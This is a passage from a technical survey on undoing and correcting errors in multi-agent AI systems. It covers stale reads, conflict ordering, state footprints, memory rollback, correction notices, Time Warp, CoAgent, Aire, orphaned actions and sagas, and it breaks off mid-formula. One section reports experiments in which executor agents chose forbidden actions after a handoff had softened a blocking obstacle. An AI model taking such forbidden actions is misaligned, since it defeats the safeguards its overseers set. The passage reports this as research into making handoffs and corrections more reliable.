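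### Two correct agents and a bad software image

One of the ten pairs shows how an error can spread when no agent makes a mistake. It ran on Kubernetes, which manages software services across a cluster of machines. Each service has a deployment that specifies, among other things, which image (packaged version of the software) to run.

A faulty update had put three services on a bad image. A repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. Meanwhile, a release agent had to prepare a canary for one of the three, a service named geo. A canary is a trial copy that receives a small share of live traffic at the next release. Without coordination, this happened:

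1. The repair agent listed the deployments and found three with the bad image.
2. The release agent read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. The release agent created the canary with the same image.
4. The repair agent restored the correct image on its three services.

Both agents reported success, but they left the cluster with a canary configured to use the bad image. No copies of the canary were running yet, so no alert would fire until the next release sent the canary live traffic.

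The fault came from the interleaving of the two tasks. If the repair agent had finished first, the release agent would have copied the correct image, and if the release agent had finished first, the repair agent would have found the canary and fixed it too. In database terms, an execution is serializable if its outcome matches that of running the transactions one at a time in some order. This execution was not serializable because its outcome matches neither order. The repair agent's closing check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked closer, though every step was correct given what the agents had read.

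The two agents exchanged no messages and never changed the same object, so a log of messages or of writes would show no link. They were linked through their reads, because the release agent copied a value left by the faulty update and the repair agent's list of deployments was complete only as long as nobody created another.

Cleaning up after a late-found error by searching the current state, as the repair agent did, can miss copies that other agents make during the search. Checking a log of reads after both agents had finished would have revealed the path from the faulty update to geo's image and then to the canary.

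Lyu and colleagues replayed the case under several methods:

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct |

Under locking, the agents deadlocked, and the release agent lost its first attempt and spent about 21 seconds waiting. Optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of the release agent's work, although only one field of the canary was wrong. The paper's system, which notifies the affected agent so that it can repair its work, took 32.8 seconds.

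How common such cases are depends on whether agents share data that changes. Khan looked for stale reads, in which an agent finishes work based on a value that another agent has since changed. Khan found none in 600 runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures, but in few of those runs did the agents share state in a way that made stale reads possible. When a planner, an executor and a monitor used a common workspace, 89 of 100 sessions had a stale read.

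A stale read doesn't always change what an agent does. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and asked them again. A reviewer assessing the shared document changed its decision in all 43 cases. An engineer that also had the original support ticket changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases, and an editor writing its own definition changed its decision in none of 100.

### What ordering by task misses

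Many agent systems rely on a plan that sets which tasks must finish before others start. Mraz and colleagues tested how well this works on four coding tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. They alternated Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and worker, averaged the results over five runs and compared four ways of ordering the work:

| Ordering | Rule |
|---|---|
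| Sequential | Tasks run one at a time |
| Uncoordinated | Tasks run in parallel, with the planned order relaxed to save time |
| Task-ordered | Tasks run in parallel but wait for those the plan puts before them |
| Conflict-ordered | As task-ordered, and tasks that touch the same data also run in a set order |

The clearest result came from a refactoring of Django, a web framework. One task removed an outdated argument, and the stored attribute of the same name, from a central component. Three parallel tasks then updated the code that used the component. Mraz and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong.

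One of the three tasks also read the deleted attribute in some debugging code, which the plan had not anticipated. Its code failed even though the task ran after the central task, as planned. That order ensured that the central task had finished, but not that its changes were compatible with later work. Two of the parallel tasks also edited the same test file, and the merge silently dropped the setup that one of them needed, so the tests could pass while checking the wrong thing.

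Running the tasks one at a time produced no errors. Task ordering cut the time by about 40% but broke the code and saved no tokens. The planner found the missing dependencies only after the plan had failed in a run and Mraz and colleagues gave it back. It then wrote a conflict-ordered plan, which succeeded with both models, ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one and used about the same number of tokens.

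The other three tasks provide less evidence about the value of conflict ordering. In the easiest task, later agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, and the work finished up to 2.4 times as fast. In the remaining two tasks, every planner wrote a defective plan, so no ordering could have produced a correct result.

The Django plan would also be a poor guide to a rollback. It links the central task to all three updates but does not link the two tasks that edited the same test file. An operator who undid one of those tasks by restoring the file would erase the other's edits without any warning from the plan.

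### State footprints

To find such links, Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's footprint, which is all the state the task reads and writes. They divide state into three scopes:

| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it | Can software restore it? | Can software reproduce it after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | Context, private files | Only the agent | Yes, from a snapshot | Files yes, context no |
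| Orchestrator | Plan, task status | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| External | Code repositories, databases, web services | Everyone with access | Only if the change is still staged; otherwise it needs compensation | Only if repeating the operation is harmless |

"External" is broader here than in "external action", because it includes shared repositories and databases that the operator of the agents may control.

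Let *R*(*a*) be everything that task *a* reads and *W*(*a*) everything it writes. Tasks *a* and *b* conflict if

*W*(*a*) ∩ (*R*(*b*) ∪ *W*(*b*)) ≠ ∅ or *W*(*b*) ∩ *R*(*a*) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one of them writes something the other reads or writes. This definition is meant for scheduling, where any conflict is a reason to put two tasks in order. For a rollback it also matters who acted first. Suppose an operator withdraws the work of agent *a*:

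| What happened earlier | Consequence of withdrawing *a*'s work |
|---|---|
| *a* wrote an item, then *b* read it | *b*'s later work may be wrong and belongs in the affected set |
| *a* read an item, then *b* wrote it | *b*'s write can stay |
| *a* wrote an item, then *b* wrote it | *b*'s write can stay if it didn't depend on *a*'s, but restoring the old value would erase it |

A footprint must include what an agent looked for and didn't find. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent deletes an attribute after finding no code that uses it, while another sees the attribute and writes code that uses it. They edit different files, so the changes merge cleanly, but the program breaks. To catch this, the software has to treat a search as a read of anything that would have matched. The same rule would have linked the repair agent's list of deployments to the canary.

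Nobody can list an agent's full footprint in advance, because the agent decides what to read as it works. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent sees through its task inputs and tool calls.

The record can still have large gaps if agents reach data by routes that the software doesn't monitor. *S-Bus* (2026), an earlier paper by Khan, presents a system that uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they read. According to Lyu and colleagues, the system couldn't detect 74% of the reads in its coding workload.

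### Restoring a snapshot can erase valid work

Undoing one write can also erase a later, valid one. The simplest way to undo a write is to restore the previous value, which database researchers call the before image. Bernstein and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose *x* starts at 1, transaction *T*₁ writes 2, transaction *T*₂ writes 3 without reading *x*, and *T*₁ then aborts. The before image of *T*₁'s write is 1, but restoring it would erase the valid 3.

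They define the correct value as the one *x* would have if *T*₁'s operations were missing from the history, which here is 3. *T*₂'s before image is 2, the value *T*₁ wrote. If *T*₂ then aborts too, restoring that image would bring back an error the database had already removed. Agents face the same risk whenever someone restores a snapshot taken after the original mistake.

Databases can prevent both problems by making each write wait until every transaction that has already written to the same item has ended. An execution is called strict if reads wait in this way too. As with cascading aborts, this helps only if the error is found before the commit. By 10:30, R's entry in the product table would have been final for 19 minutes, and other agents could have written to the table throughout. If they made one valid change a minute, restoring the table from a 10:10 snapshot to remove the wrong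 entry would also erase about 20 valid changes.

Removing only the bad write requires knowing what later writes did. Suppose a shared record shows 0 units on order, B adds 1,200 for its mistaken purchase, and another agent adds 300 for a separate order, bringing the total to 1,500. Restoring the original 0 would lose the second order, while subtracting B's 1,200 would correctly leave 300. But if the other agent had instead replaced the total with a fresh count of 500, B's 1,200 would already be gone, and subtracting it would give −700.

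Lyu and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of write. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before, as the fresh count does. A read-modify-write builds on the existing value, as the addition does. Recovery software needs a log of which kind each write was, because it can't determine this from the final number alone.

The danger is greater when agents don't know that others are changing an item they share. In a small test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and in all 20 trials at least one agent's write silently replaced another's. If each agent saves only the old value it saw for recovery, the saved values may not include the other agents' work at all.

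A three-way merge of the kind Waghmare and Sufi tested can remove one agent's edit to a file and keep the others. However, it compares text and doesn't check whether the remaining parts still work together. If the withdrawn edit added a function and another agent has since written code in a different file that calls it, the merge will remove the function without reporting a conflict and leave the call broken. A log of the second agent's reads would show that its work depended on the withdrawn edit.

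A task that changed several systems is harder still to undo, because each system tracks versions differently. A repository and a database may both offer snapshots, but restoring them to the same minute may leave them at different stages of the task. Mraz and colleagues propose attaching a task identifier to every tool call and passing it on to every system the call reaches. To abort the task, the orchestrator would undo only the writes with that identifier and the work of tasks that had read them. The proposal is only a design, and they list common versioning rules for files, databases and web services among the open problems.

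### Memory that outlasts the run

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a store of facts, preferences and lessons from earlier runs. Suppose R saves "this supplier sells packs of 10" in its memory. The operator finds the error, rolls all four agents back to 10:00 and deals with the payment, but the checkpoints don't cover the memory, so the note remains. A week later R starts a new order, retrieves the note and again asks for ten times too many packs.

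Bad entries also get copied. *Always-On Agents* notes that a deleted fact may survive in raw logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories, learned procedures and embeddings (numerical representations used to search text by meaning). Deleting the original entry leaves these copies in use. If several agents read the same store, each can act on the entry and write its own conclusions. This resembles the branching model of messages, except that there is no limit on how much later an agent may read the entry.

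One method the survey covers withdraws everything derived from an entry as soon as that entry becomes invalid, then restores only what passes a new check. Like dependency-guided repair, this method requires knowing what each item was derived from. Summaries often lose that information. For example, a summary might combine R's wrong pack size with ten correct facts about the supplier without naming a source for any of them, so software can't identify which part to withdraw.

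Users may also not know that an entry exists. An audit cited in the survey found that the system had created 96% of 2,050 entries from real agent memories without the user asking.

The survey models a memory entry as a record with eight fields, including the remembered content. Two of the other fields are essential for a rollback. Provenance records where the entry came from, so an operator who knows the source was wrong can find the entry. A recovery handle links the entry to the decisions and outside effects it influenced, so the operator can find what else to check. Most of the memory systems in the survey explicitly store only the content.

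An old entry can be marked as replaced by a newer one instead of being deleted, because it may still be needed. But many systems store memories as plain text, with no field for such a mark.

Research has concentrated on saving and finding memories. The 27 works with some form of rollback in *Always-On Agents* are about 6% of the 435 it classified, and the other stages of a memory's life received more attention:

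| Stage | Works, of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 |
| Writing them | 200 |
| Updating them | 127 |
| Auditing their use | 88 |
| Forgetting them | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

These counts describe a selected set of papers, not the whole field, and a work can appear under several stages. The selection probably favors rollback, because most search rounds looked for work on recovery, deletion and control. The figure of 27 also combines three abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world. Interest appears to be growing, since none of the works from before 2025 covered rollback and 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

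## Correcting downstream agents instead of rolling them back

An operator can also send a downstream agent a correction notice, a message that something it relied on has changed, instead of rolling it back. In the running example, P and B would learn that a pack holds 100 units, not 10, and each would repair whatever it had done with the wrong number. N would get no notice, because it never used that number.

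A correction notice preserves work that a rollback would discard, and it can reach agents that the operator cannot restore. But the receiving agent has to work out which of its own steps were affected, so the method is only as reliable as that agent's judgment.

### Anti-messages

An early way of withdrawing a message came from computer simulation. In *Virtual Time* (1985), Jefferson described Time Warp, which synchronizes the parts of a simulation running on different processors. Each message carries a timestamp in simulated time, and each process must handle its messages in timestamp order. A process handles the messages it has without waiting for others that may still be on their way. If a message with an earlier timestamp then arrives, the process rolls back to that time and continues from there.

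By then it may have sent messages that it shouldn't have. Whenever a process sends a message, Time Warp therefore keeps a negative copy, the anti-message, in the sender's output queue. The two are identical except for their sign, and they cancel each other when they meet in the same queue. To unsend a message, the process sends the anti-message after it. The effect depends on what has happened to the original:

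| Original message | Effect of the anti-message |
|---|---|
| Arrived, not yet processed | Both disappear, and nobody rolls back |
| Already processed | The receiver rolls back to the time of the message and sends anti-messages for what it has sent since |
| Still in transit | The anti-message waits and cancels the original when it arrives |

Jefferson points out that this scheme can't produce a domino effect. A message's receiving time must be later than its sending time, so unsending everything a process sent after time *t* can only push other processes back to times after *t*. At worst, they all return to the point where the first rollback ended. The scheme needs a saved state close to any such point, and Jefferson assumes for simplicity that the system saves one after every event. With those saved states, R would return to 10:11, P to 10:12 and B to 10:14, and N would not roll back. Replaying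 each agent's log up to the error gives the same result.

Time Warp also has a rule for when an action is safe to make final. Global virtual time is the earliest time among all the processes' clocks and the sending times of all unprocessed messages. No rollback can go back past it, so the system can release any earlier output. The rule works because Time Warp rolls back only when a message arrives late. R's message arrived on time but was wrong. By 10:16 the agents had processed every message, so global virtual time would have moved past the payment 14 minutes before the operator found the mistake.

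Time Warp hides rollbacks from the program, so the program needs no code to handle them. A language model may not need to roll back, because it can read an explanation of what changed.

### Notices that flow one way

CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues built for agents working on the same live systems, relies on this ability. When one agent changes something that another has read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the reader's context. The reader decides whether the change matters. If the other agent has only added a line to a log file, for example, the reader can carry on. If the change does matter, the reader repairs the steps that relied on the old value and keeps the rest.

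If every agent received a notice of every relevant change, the repairs might never end. Lyu and colleagues give the example of one agent that has to set *x* to *y*/2 while another has to set *y* to *x*/2. Suppose both values start at 8 and the agents work at the same speed:

| Round | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| First writes | 4 | 4 |
| First repairs | 2 | 2 |
| Second repairs | 1 | 1 |

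Each repair makes the other agent's value outdated, so the numbers keep halving. But the task is easy if the agents take turns. If the first agent starts, *x* becomes 4 and *y* becomes 2, and both are finished.

CoAgent therefore puts the agents in a fixed order before they start, and sends notices only from an earlier agent to a later one. The first agent sets *x* to 4 and receives no notice about *y*. The second, which had set *y* to 4, receives a notice that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if they had taken turns, although they worked at the same time.

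The software has to apply this order to reads and writes as well:

- **Filtered reads.** An agent sees its own changes and those of earlier agents, but not those of later ones. If a later agent has already overwritten a file, CoAgent gives the earlier agent a saved copy of the old version. Where it can't keep copies, as with a large database, it undoes the later agents' changes, runs the read and tells those agents what it undid.
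- **Registered inverses.** Changes take effect immediately, so an earlier agent's change may arrive after a later agent's. CoAgent then undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's and puts the other one back. Each tool needs an inverse for this, and it has to save what the inverse will need before it acts. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy.
- **Waiting.** A tool with no inverse, such as one that makes payments, can't run until every earlier agent has committed its work.

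Inverses may be easier to provide than one might expect, at least for infrastructure. When Lyu and colleagues had an agent build tools for a Kubernetes system, all 12 tools that changed anything had a working inverse.

On ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its correctness was about 5% lower than when running them one after the other. In five of its 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice it received was relevant. Locking and abort-and-retry saved little or no time on the same tasks. Agents with no coordination were slightly faster than CoAgent but rarely finished in a correct state.

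Those five trials matter because the system's guarantee depends on that judgment. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches what the agents would have produced by taking turns in the fixed order. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed alone, uses only registered tools, reads each notice before its next action, and then repairs exactly the steps that depended on the old value. Software can restrict agents to registered tools and ensure that notices are delivered, but nothing enforces a correct repair.

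The tests also covered only agents writing at the same time, so a notice could arrive seconds after the change, while the receiver was still working or had only just finished. Errors found late are harder for CoAgent to handle because it deletes the material for an agent's inverses when the agent commits. B would have committed long before 10:30, so that material would already be gone.

A fixed order among agents doesn't suit a planner and its workers either. Lyu and colleagues limit their goal to peers, excluding a parent's subagents. P asks R questions and R sends back answers, so neither can always come first. Ordering messages instead of agents, as Time Warp does, would avoid this problem. A correction to R's 10:12 answer could then affect P's later steps, and through them R's later steps, but never the work R did before 10:12.

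### Whether models act on a correction

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when an upstream agent explicitly withdraws a message after a downstream agent has acted on it. The closest evidence comes from studies of memories that go out of date and of agents that inherit someone else's mistake.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that an old fact no longer holds. In one example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop planning around the bicycle. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. It tests each scenario with a direct question about whether the old fact is still true, a question that assumes it is ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and a request whose answer depends on the new fact,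 such as a commute plan for the week.

The best model scored 55.2% overall. Models often found the newer information but did not act on it. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and current models may well do better.

A correction notice removes part of this difficulty by stating that the old fact has changed, which Chao and colleagues deliberately left unstated. But a notice that a pack holds 100 units doesn't mention the payment, the delivery slot or an entry in a purchasing plan, so the receiver still has to work out which of them it affects. P's instruction to buy 120 packs also presupposes the old number, much like the benchmark's second type of question. Software could list the consequences in the notice if it had a record of the dependencies, but they are hard to extract from text. *PACMI*'s benchmark, for example, uses links supplied by annotation, and the paper leaves inferring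 them to future work.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that were filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, after each had entered a wrong value. Another model then took over, with the wrong value still in the grid. They did this from 319 starting points, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as the new models, and varied only the history the new model read. They scored the new model by the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries it got right.

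| History given to the new model | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Rewritten to show the first agent entering the correct value | 44% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

An explicit correction clearly helped, although about a third of the entries were still wrong. The 24-step limit may account for some of these errors, since most runs reached it. The correction also came in a user message, and a model might give less weight to the same correction from another agent.

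The rewritten history also contained the correct value, but it made the result slightly worse than no edit. This may be because models use the history to work out what remains to be done, an explanation that Pakhomov and colleagues leave open. If the history already shows the right value, there is no reason to go back and fix the grid.

Their second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the experimenters either kept or removed the change, and gave the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure.

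| State of the database | Tasks completed, success receipt | Tasks completed, failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

In both cases, the accurate receipt worked better. These figures combine GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Eight models from four providers were tested, and for seven of them the value of a success receipt depended on the true state of the database in the same direction, at the 95% confidence level. The result for the eighth, GPT-4o mini, was unclear.

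B would be in a similar position after a rollback to 10:00. The supplier would have the money, but B's restored context would contain no record of the payment. The experiment used a receipt that denied the change, which is stronger than omitting it, but the result still suggests that a history with no trace of a change can handicap an agent when the change has not been undone in the outside world.

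### Corrections that weaken on the way

So far the notice has gone straight to the agent that needs it, but in many systems it would pass through other agents first. P might receive R's correction and tell B that "R has revised its supplier data, so it may be worth checking the order". This is accurate, but P hasn't told B to stop.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their tasks, a reviewer with access to the full records found a reason an action must not go ahead yet, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor, which had to choose an action without seeing the underlying policy. The reviewer identified the reason correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later failure came from the handoff or the executor.

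| Treatment of the obstacle in the handoff | Obstacle lost its force | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the main fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

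The handoff often still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality or something to check later. The experimenters designed these conditions to put pressure on the message and told the executor that an explicit obstacle was binding but a caveat was not. The percentages therefore show how much wording can matter, not how often agents in ordinary use ignore a warning.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair 64 of the weakened handoffs, running each with two executors. Without a repair, the executors chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Adding a full description of the obstacle lowered this to zero. The description had four parts: an order to stop, the unmet condition, the person or role able to resolve it, and a safe alternative. When the experimenters left out only the order to stop, the rate was 7.0%. In a separate set of runs, the order to stop alone prevented every forbidden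 action, while the unmet condition alone left the rate at 73.4%.

A simple prompt to check for authorization worked almost as well, with a rate of 1.6%, but it changed only the executor's behavior. The handoff stayed as weak as before, so the next agent to read it would have needed the same prompt.

These were invented office tasks with a short list of possible actions, and the messages were warnings, not withdrawals, but they still suggest how to write a correction notice. "A pack holds 100 units" gives B a fact, while "Do not act on the order for 120 packs; ask the operator before buying anything" gives it a limit and an alternative. Agents should also forward the original notice along with anything they add. The same precaution prevents the repeated rollbacks that can occur when each process announces only its own rollback.

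### A notice or a clean context

The alternative to a correction notice is to delete the wrong message and everything that depended on it from the receiver's context, then have the agent redo those steps. One reason to delete the message is that models do worse once their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Pakhomov and colleagues cite research showing this effect, which also occurs in larger models. Another reason is that an agent might still follow the original message after receiving a correction notice. Gong and colleagues found that agents adopted an upstream agent's wrong answer despite having the right evidence.

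The two methods fail in different ways:

| | Correction notice | Removal and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong message | Stays in the context | Gone, if every copy is found |
| Choice of what to redo | The receiving agent's judgment | The dependency graph |
| Model calls | Only for the repairs | For every removed step |
| Record of outside actions | Kept | Lost unless someone adds it back |
| Typical failure | The agent dismisses the notice or misses a consequence | A missing link leaves the error in place, or the agent repeats an action |

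Nobody seems to have directly compared correction with removal on messages between agents. The rewritten histories in the grid experiment don't test removal, because they replaced the mistake with a false success. Pakhomov and colleagues describe a study by Gumaan in which deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context led agents to repeat the failed call more often than the other methods did, and to complete no more tasks. The models in that study had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger ones that most agents use.

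Whether to correct the receiving agent or roll it back probably depends on what it has already done. If an analyst has only written a paragraph based on a wrong figure, removing the figure and rewriting the paragraph takes little work and leaves no trace of the error. B, however, has paid a supplier and needs a record of the payment. An operator can also combine the methods by removing the wrong message, rerunning the affected reasoning and adding an accurate note about any action still in effect. In AgentRewind, rollback without notes did worse than no rollback, which favors this combination, though the results come from single agents.

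### Agents that belong to someone else

Suppose the supplier has its own agent, which received B's order for 120 packs and booked a truck. The buyer's operator can't restore that agent to an earlier checkpoint, delete anything from its context or read its log. The operator can only ask the supplier to correct its records, and the supplier has to decide whether to trust the request.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses this problem for ordinary web services. It describes Aire, a system meant to clean up after an attack or an administrator's mistake that has spread from one company's service to another's. No central program directs the repair, because there is no authority that all the services trust.

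Each service runs its own copy of Aire, which logs incoming and outgoing requests and gives each request and response an identifier. When an administrator identifies the request that caused the trouble, Aire restores the affected database entries on that service and reruns the requests that used them. If a rerun changes something that the service had sent elsewhere, Aire sends the other service one of four repair requests:

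| Repair request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Replace | Treat an earlier request as if it had this corrected content |
| Delete | Treat an earlier request as if it had never arrived |
| Create | Add a request that should have arrived in the past |
| Replace response | Treat an earlier reply as if it had this corrected content |

The second service then repairs itself in the same way and may send its own repair requests. For the order of 120 packs, the buyer would send a "replace" request with the original order's identifier and the number 12. A "create" request is more complicated because the services have no common clock, so the sender identifies two earlier requests and the receiver runs the new one as if it had arrived between them.

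If an identifier were enough to authorize a repair, anyone who stole a list of identifiers could alter a service's past requests. Aire therefore requires credentials with every repair request and lets the receiving service decide whether to allow it, under stricter rules than for normal requests if it chooses. By default, only the user or program that made the original request can change or delete it. The default policy also rejects "create" repairs, because they have no original sender to compare with.

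With Aire, a service can repair its own data even when other services are offline. If a rerun needs an answer from another service, Aire supplies a temporary "timed out" response, which web software has to be able to handle anyway, and repairs the result again when the real answer arrives. Aire queues repair requests that it can't deliver because a service is offline or the user's credentials have expired. If the credentials have expired, the request waits until the user logs in and renews them.

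During a repair, some services will have corrected data while others won't. Chandra and colleagues propose making a repair look to other programs like a normal request from another user. Suppose an attacker changes a stored value from *a* to *b*, a customer's program reads *b*, and a repair then restores *a*. To the program, this looks the same as another user writing *a*. Software that already handles several users at once therefore needs no special preparation for partly repaired data.

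A repair can break the guarantees of some services. A lock service guarantees that only one program at a time holds a lock, but a repair could give the lock to a second program while the first is still using it. A service that guarantees a permanent version history can't delete a bad version. Aire instead starts a new branch without the bad version, copies the valid later changes to it and makes it the current branch. The old branch stays available. Chandra (2013) studied ten popular services, including Dropbox and GitHub, in *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* and concluded that most either need no change or could add such branches.

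### Testing repair between services

Chandra and colleagues knew of no serious real attack that had spread this way, so they built four scenarios:

- **A faulty login service.** An administrator leaves a test setting on, which lets an attacker join a question-and-answer forum as someone else. The attacker posts a question containing code, the forum passes the code to a code-sharing site, and a user downloads it.
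- **A wrong entry in an access list.** An administrator accidentally gives an attacker access to two spreadsheet services, and the attacker changes data in both.
- **An unprotected access list.** The administrator makes the list itself editable by anyone. The attacker adds a name to it and then changes the spreadsheets.
- **Copied data.** The attacker changes one spreadsheet, and a script copies the change to another.

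Aire recovered from all four scenarios, and the administrator only had to identify the original mistake. In the first scenario, canceling the wrong setting led the login service to correct its reply to the forum. The forum removed the false account and its question, then sent the code-sharing site a request to delete the code. The forum had also sent a daily email containing the question, and Aire could only show the administrator what that email should have contained.

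Chandra repeated the first scenario with the code-sharing site offline. The login service and the forum recovered immediately, which closed the security hole. The code disappeared once the code-sharing site was back online. In the spreadsheet scenarios, a service with expired credentials stayed corrupted until the user renewed them.

With 100 legitimate users on the forum, Aire reran 105 of the forum's 2,196 requests. This took 84 seconds, versus 178 for the original activity, even though each rerun request took about ten times as long as the first time. In normal use, Aire reduced the forum's throughput by 19% for reading and 30% for writing, and its logs took up 6 to 9 kilobytes per request.

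### From web services to agents

Aire's repairs reach every affected service only if all of them run Aire, a requirement that is difficult for agents to meet. If a service doesn't run it, its administrator has to clean up by hand, and so do the administrators of any services that received the error from it.

Rerunning a request must also be deterministic. If it is, Chandra and colleagues argue, repairs move forward in time until they reach the present and stop. Aire makes reruns repeatable by recording random inputs and reusing them. An agent that redoes a step may word its messages differently, and Aire would treat each new wording as a correction to send on. The supplier's agent might have to redo its work because "12 packs, please" had become "please send 12 packs". Comparing the meaning of the two messages would prevent most of these false corrections, but it would require another judgment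 by a model.

Aire's approach to partly repaired states is easier to apply to agents. A supplier's agent that can already handle order changes from customers could treat "replace 120 with 12" as another one. It could accept the change, refuse it because the truck has left, or ask a person. The buyer would get a clear answer without needing control over the supplier's system.

Agents at different organizations can already exchange messages through common protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A), and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools. Lyu and colleagues list both among the systems that can supply the communication channel CoAgent needs. CoAgent itself adds the fixed order, the notices and the inverses. Two companies would also have to agree on lasting identifiers for messages, on who may withdraw a message, and on what the receiver must do if it has already acted on it, for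 a withdrawal to work between them.

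## Actions that have already reached the outside world

Withdrawing a message doesn't recover money that an agent spent because of it. At 10:30 the supplier has B's payment, whatever the agents' contexts contain by then, and someone has to decide how to handle it. The right repair depends on what kind of mistake the payment was.

### Testing whether an action is orphaned

The withdrawal of a message *m* orphans an action *a* if all of these conditions hold:

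1. *a* took effect outside the system, and nothing has cancelled the effect since.
2. The agent would not have taken *a* without *m*.
3. The sender has withdrawn *m*, either by correcting it or by returning to a state from before it sent it.

An agent's log may not show whether an action took effect. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, but the log records only that no answer came. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) therefore separates events in the world from the software's observations of them. The removal test shows whether an action depended on a withdrawn message, provided the tester removes all the withdrawn messages together.

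B's payment meets all the conditions and was also wrong. N would not have sent its email without P's 10:05 message, so the email's status depends on whether P withdraws that message. A classical rollback to 10:00 withdraws the message, but replaying each agent's log up to the error does not.

Several other mistakes can look the same on a bank statement or in a log:

| Mistake | Example | Did it take effect? | Does the message stand? | What needs repair |
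|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action | The bank rejects B's payment | No | Yes | Nothing outside the system |
| Duplicated action | B pays twice for one order, perhaps after a restore | Yes, twice | Yes | One of the two payments |
| Wrong action with sound reasons | P says 12 packs and B enters 21 | Yes | Yes | The payment, but nothing upstream |
| Orphaned action | B pays for 120 packs because of R's mistake | Yes | No | Possibly the payment, and anything else that relied on the message |

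Orphaned actions differ from what Trofimov and Novikov call "orphaned compensation", which is a refund that software issues without confirming whether the payment went through. They count this as a mistake even if the payment did go through, because the software had not confirmed that when it issued the refund.

Of the eight anomalies they describe, "contaminated speculation" is the closest to an orphaned action. In their example, one branch of a workflow reserves a room and another sends invitations that name the room. The workflow then abandons the first branch and releases the room, but the invitations have already gone out. Their analogy is a database transaction that reads a value which another transaction wrote and later rolls back.

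### Orphaned actions that turn out to be right

If a rollback orphans N's email, the customer needs no remedy, because the order will ship as the email promised. A retraction would only confuse them. The company still needs to repair its records so that N can link the earlier email to any new message from P instead of writing to the customer twice.

A payment can also be correct by luck. Suppose R answers "12 packs" from an outdated catalogue and then withdraws the answer, but the current catalogue gives the same number. Refunding the payment and reordering would take time and perhaps incur a fee, and the company would end up with the same order. It makes more sense to keep the payment and record the current catalogue as the reason for it.

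There are two exceptions. First, if a manager approved the payment after reading the withdrawn message, the manager should review that approval, because a correct amount doesn't make it sound. Second, the action may be only partly right. For example, B might have bought the correct number of packs but paid for express delivery because the same message said stock would run out tomorrow.

Software that follows dependencies won't detect any of this by itself. *MemTX* (2026) presents a transactional memory for agents in which withdrawing a belief triggers compensation for every reversible tool action derived from it. This rule would require refunding the lucky payment too. However, *MemTX* logs the compensation as an obligation rather than carrying it out, so a person could still check whether the action was right.

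### Sagas

The standard method for undoing work that others can already see comes from databases, where a long transaction ties up data that shorter ones need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each commits separately, so other users can see and use its result before the saga finishes. The database guarantees that either all the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the effects of those that did.

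Let *T*ᵢ be step *i* and *C*ᵢ its compensation. If step *j* fails, the full sequence of events is

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Step *j* needs no compensation because each step takes effect completely or not at all. The compensations run in reverse because later steps may rely on earlier ones. Suppose B opens an account with the supplier, pays a deposit into it and books a delivery against the deposit. To undo this, B should cancel the delivery, recover the deposit and then close the account. If it closed the account first, it might be unable to recover the deposit.

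An error found late calls for different compensations. Suppose step *j* contained the error but ran without a problem, and all *n* steps finished. The steps before *j* are sound and can stand, while *j* and anything that relied on it are suspect. If every later step relied on it, the compensations are

*C*ₙ, …, *C*ⱼ₊₁, *C*ⱼ

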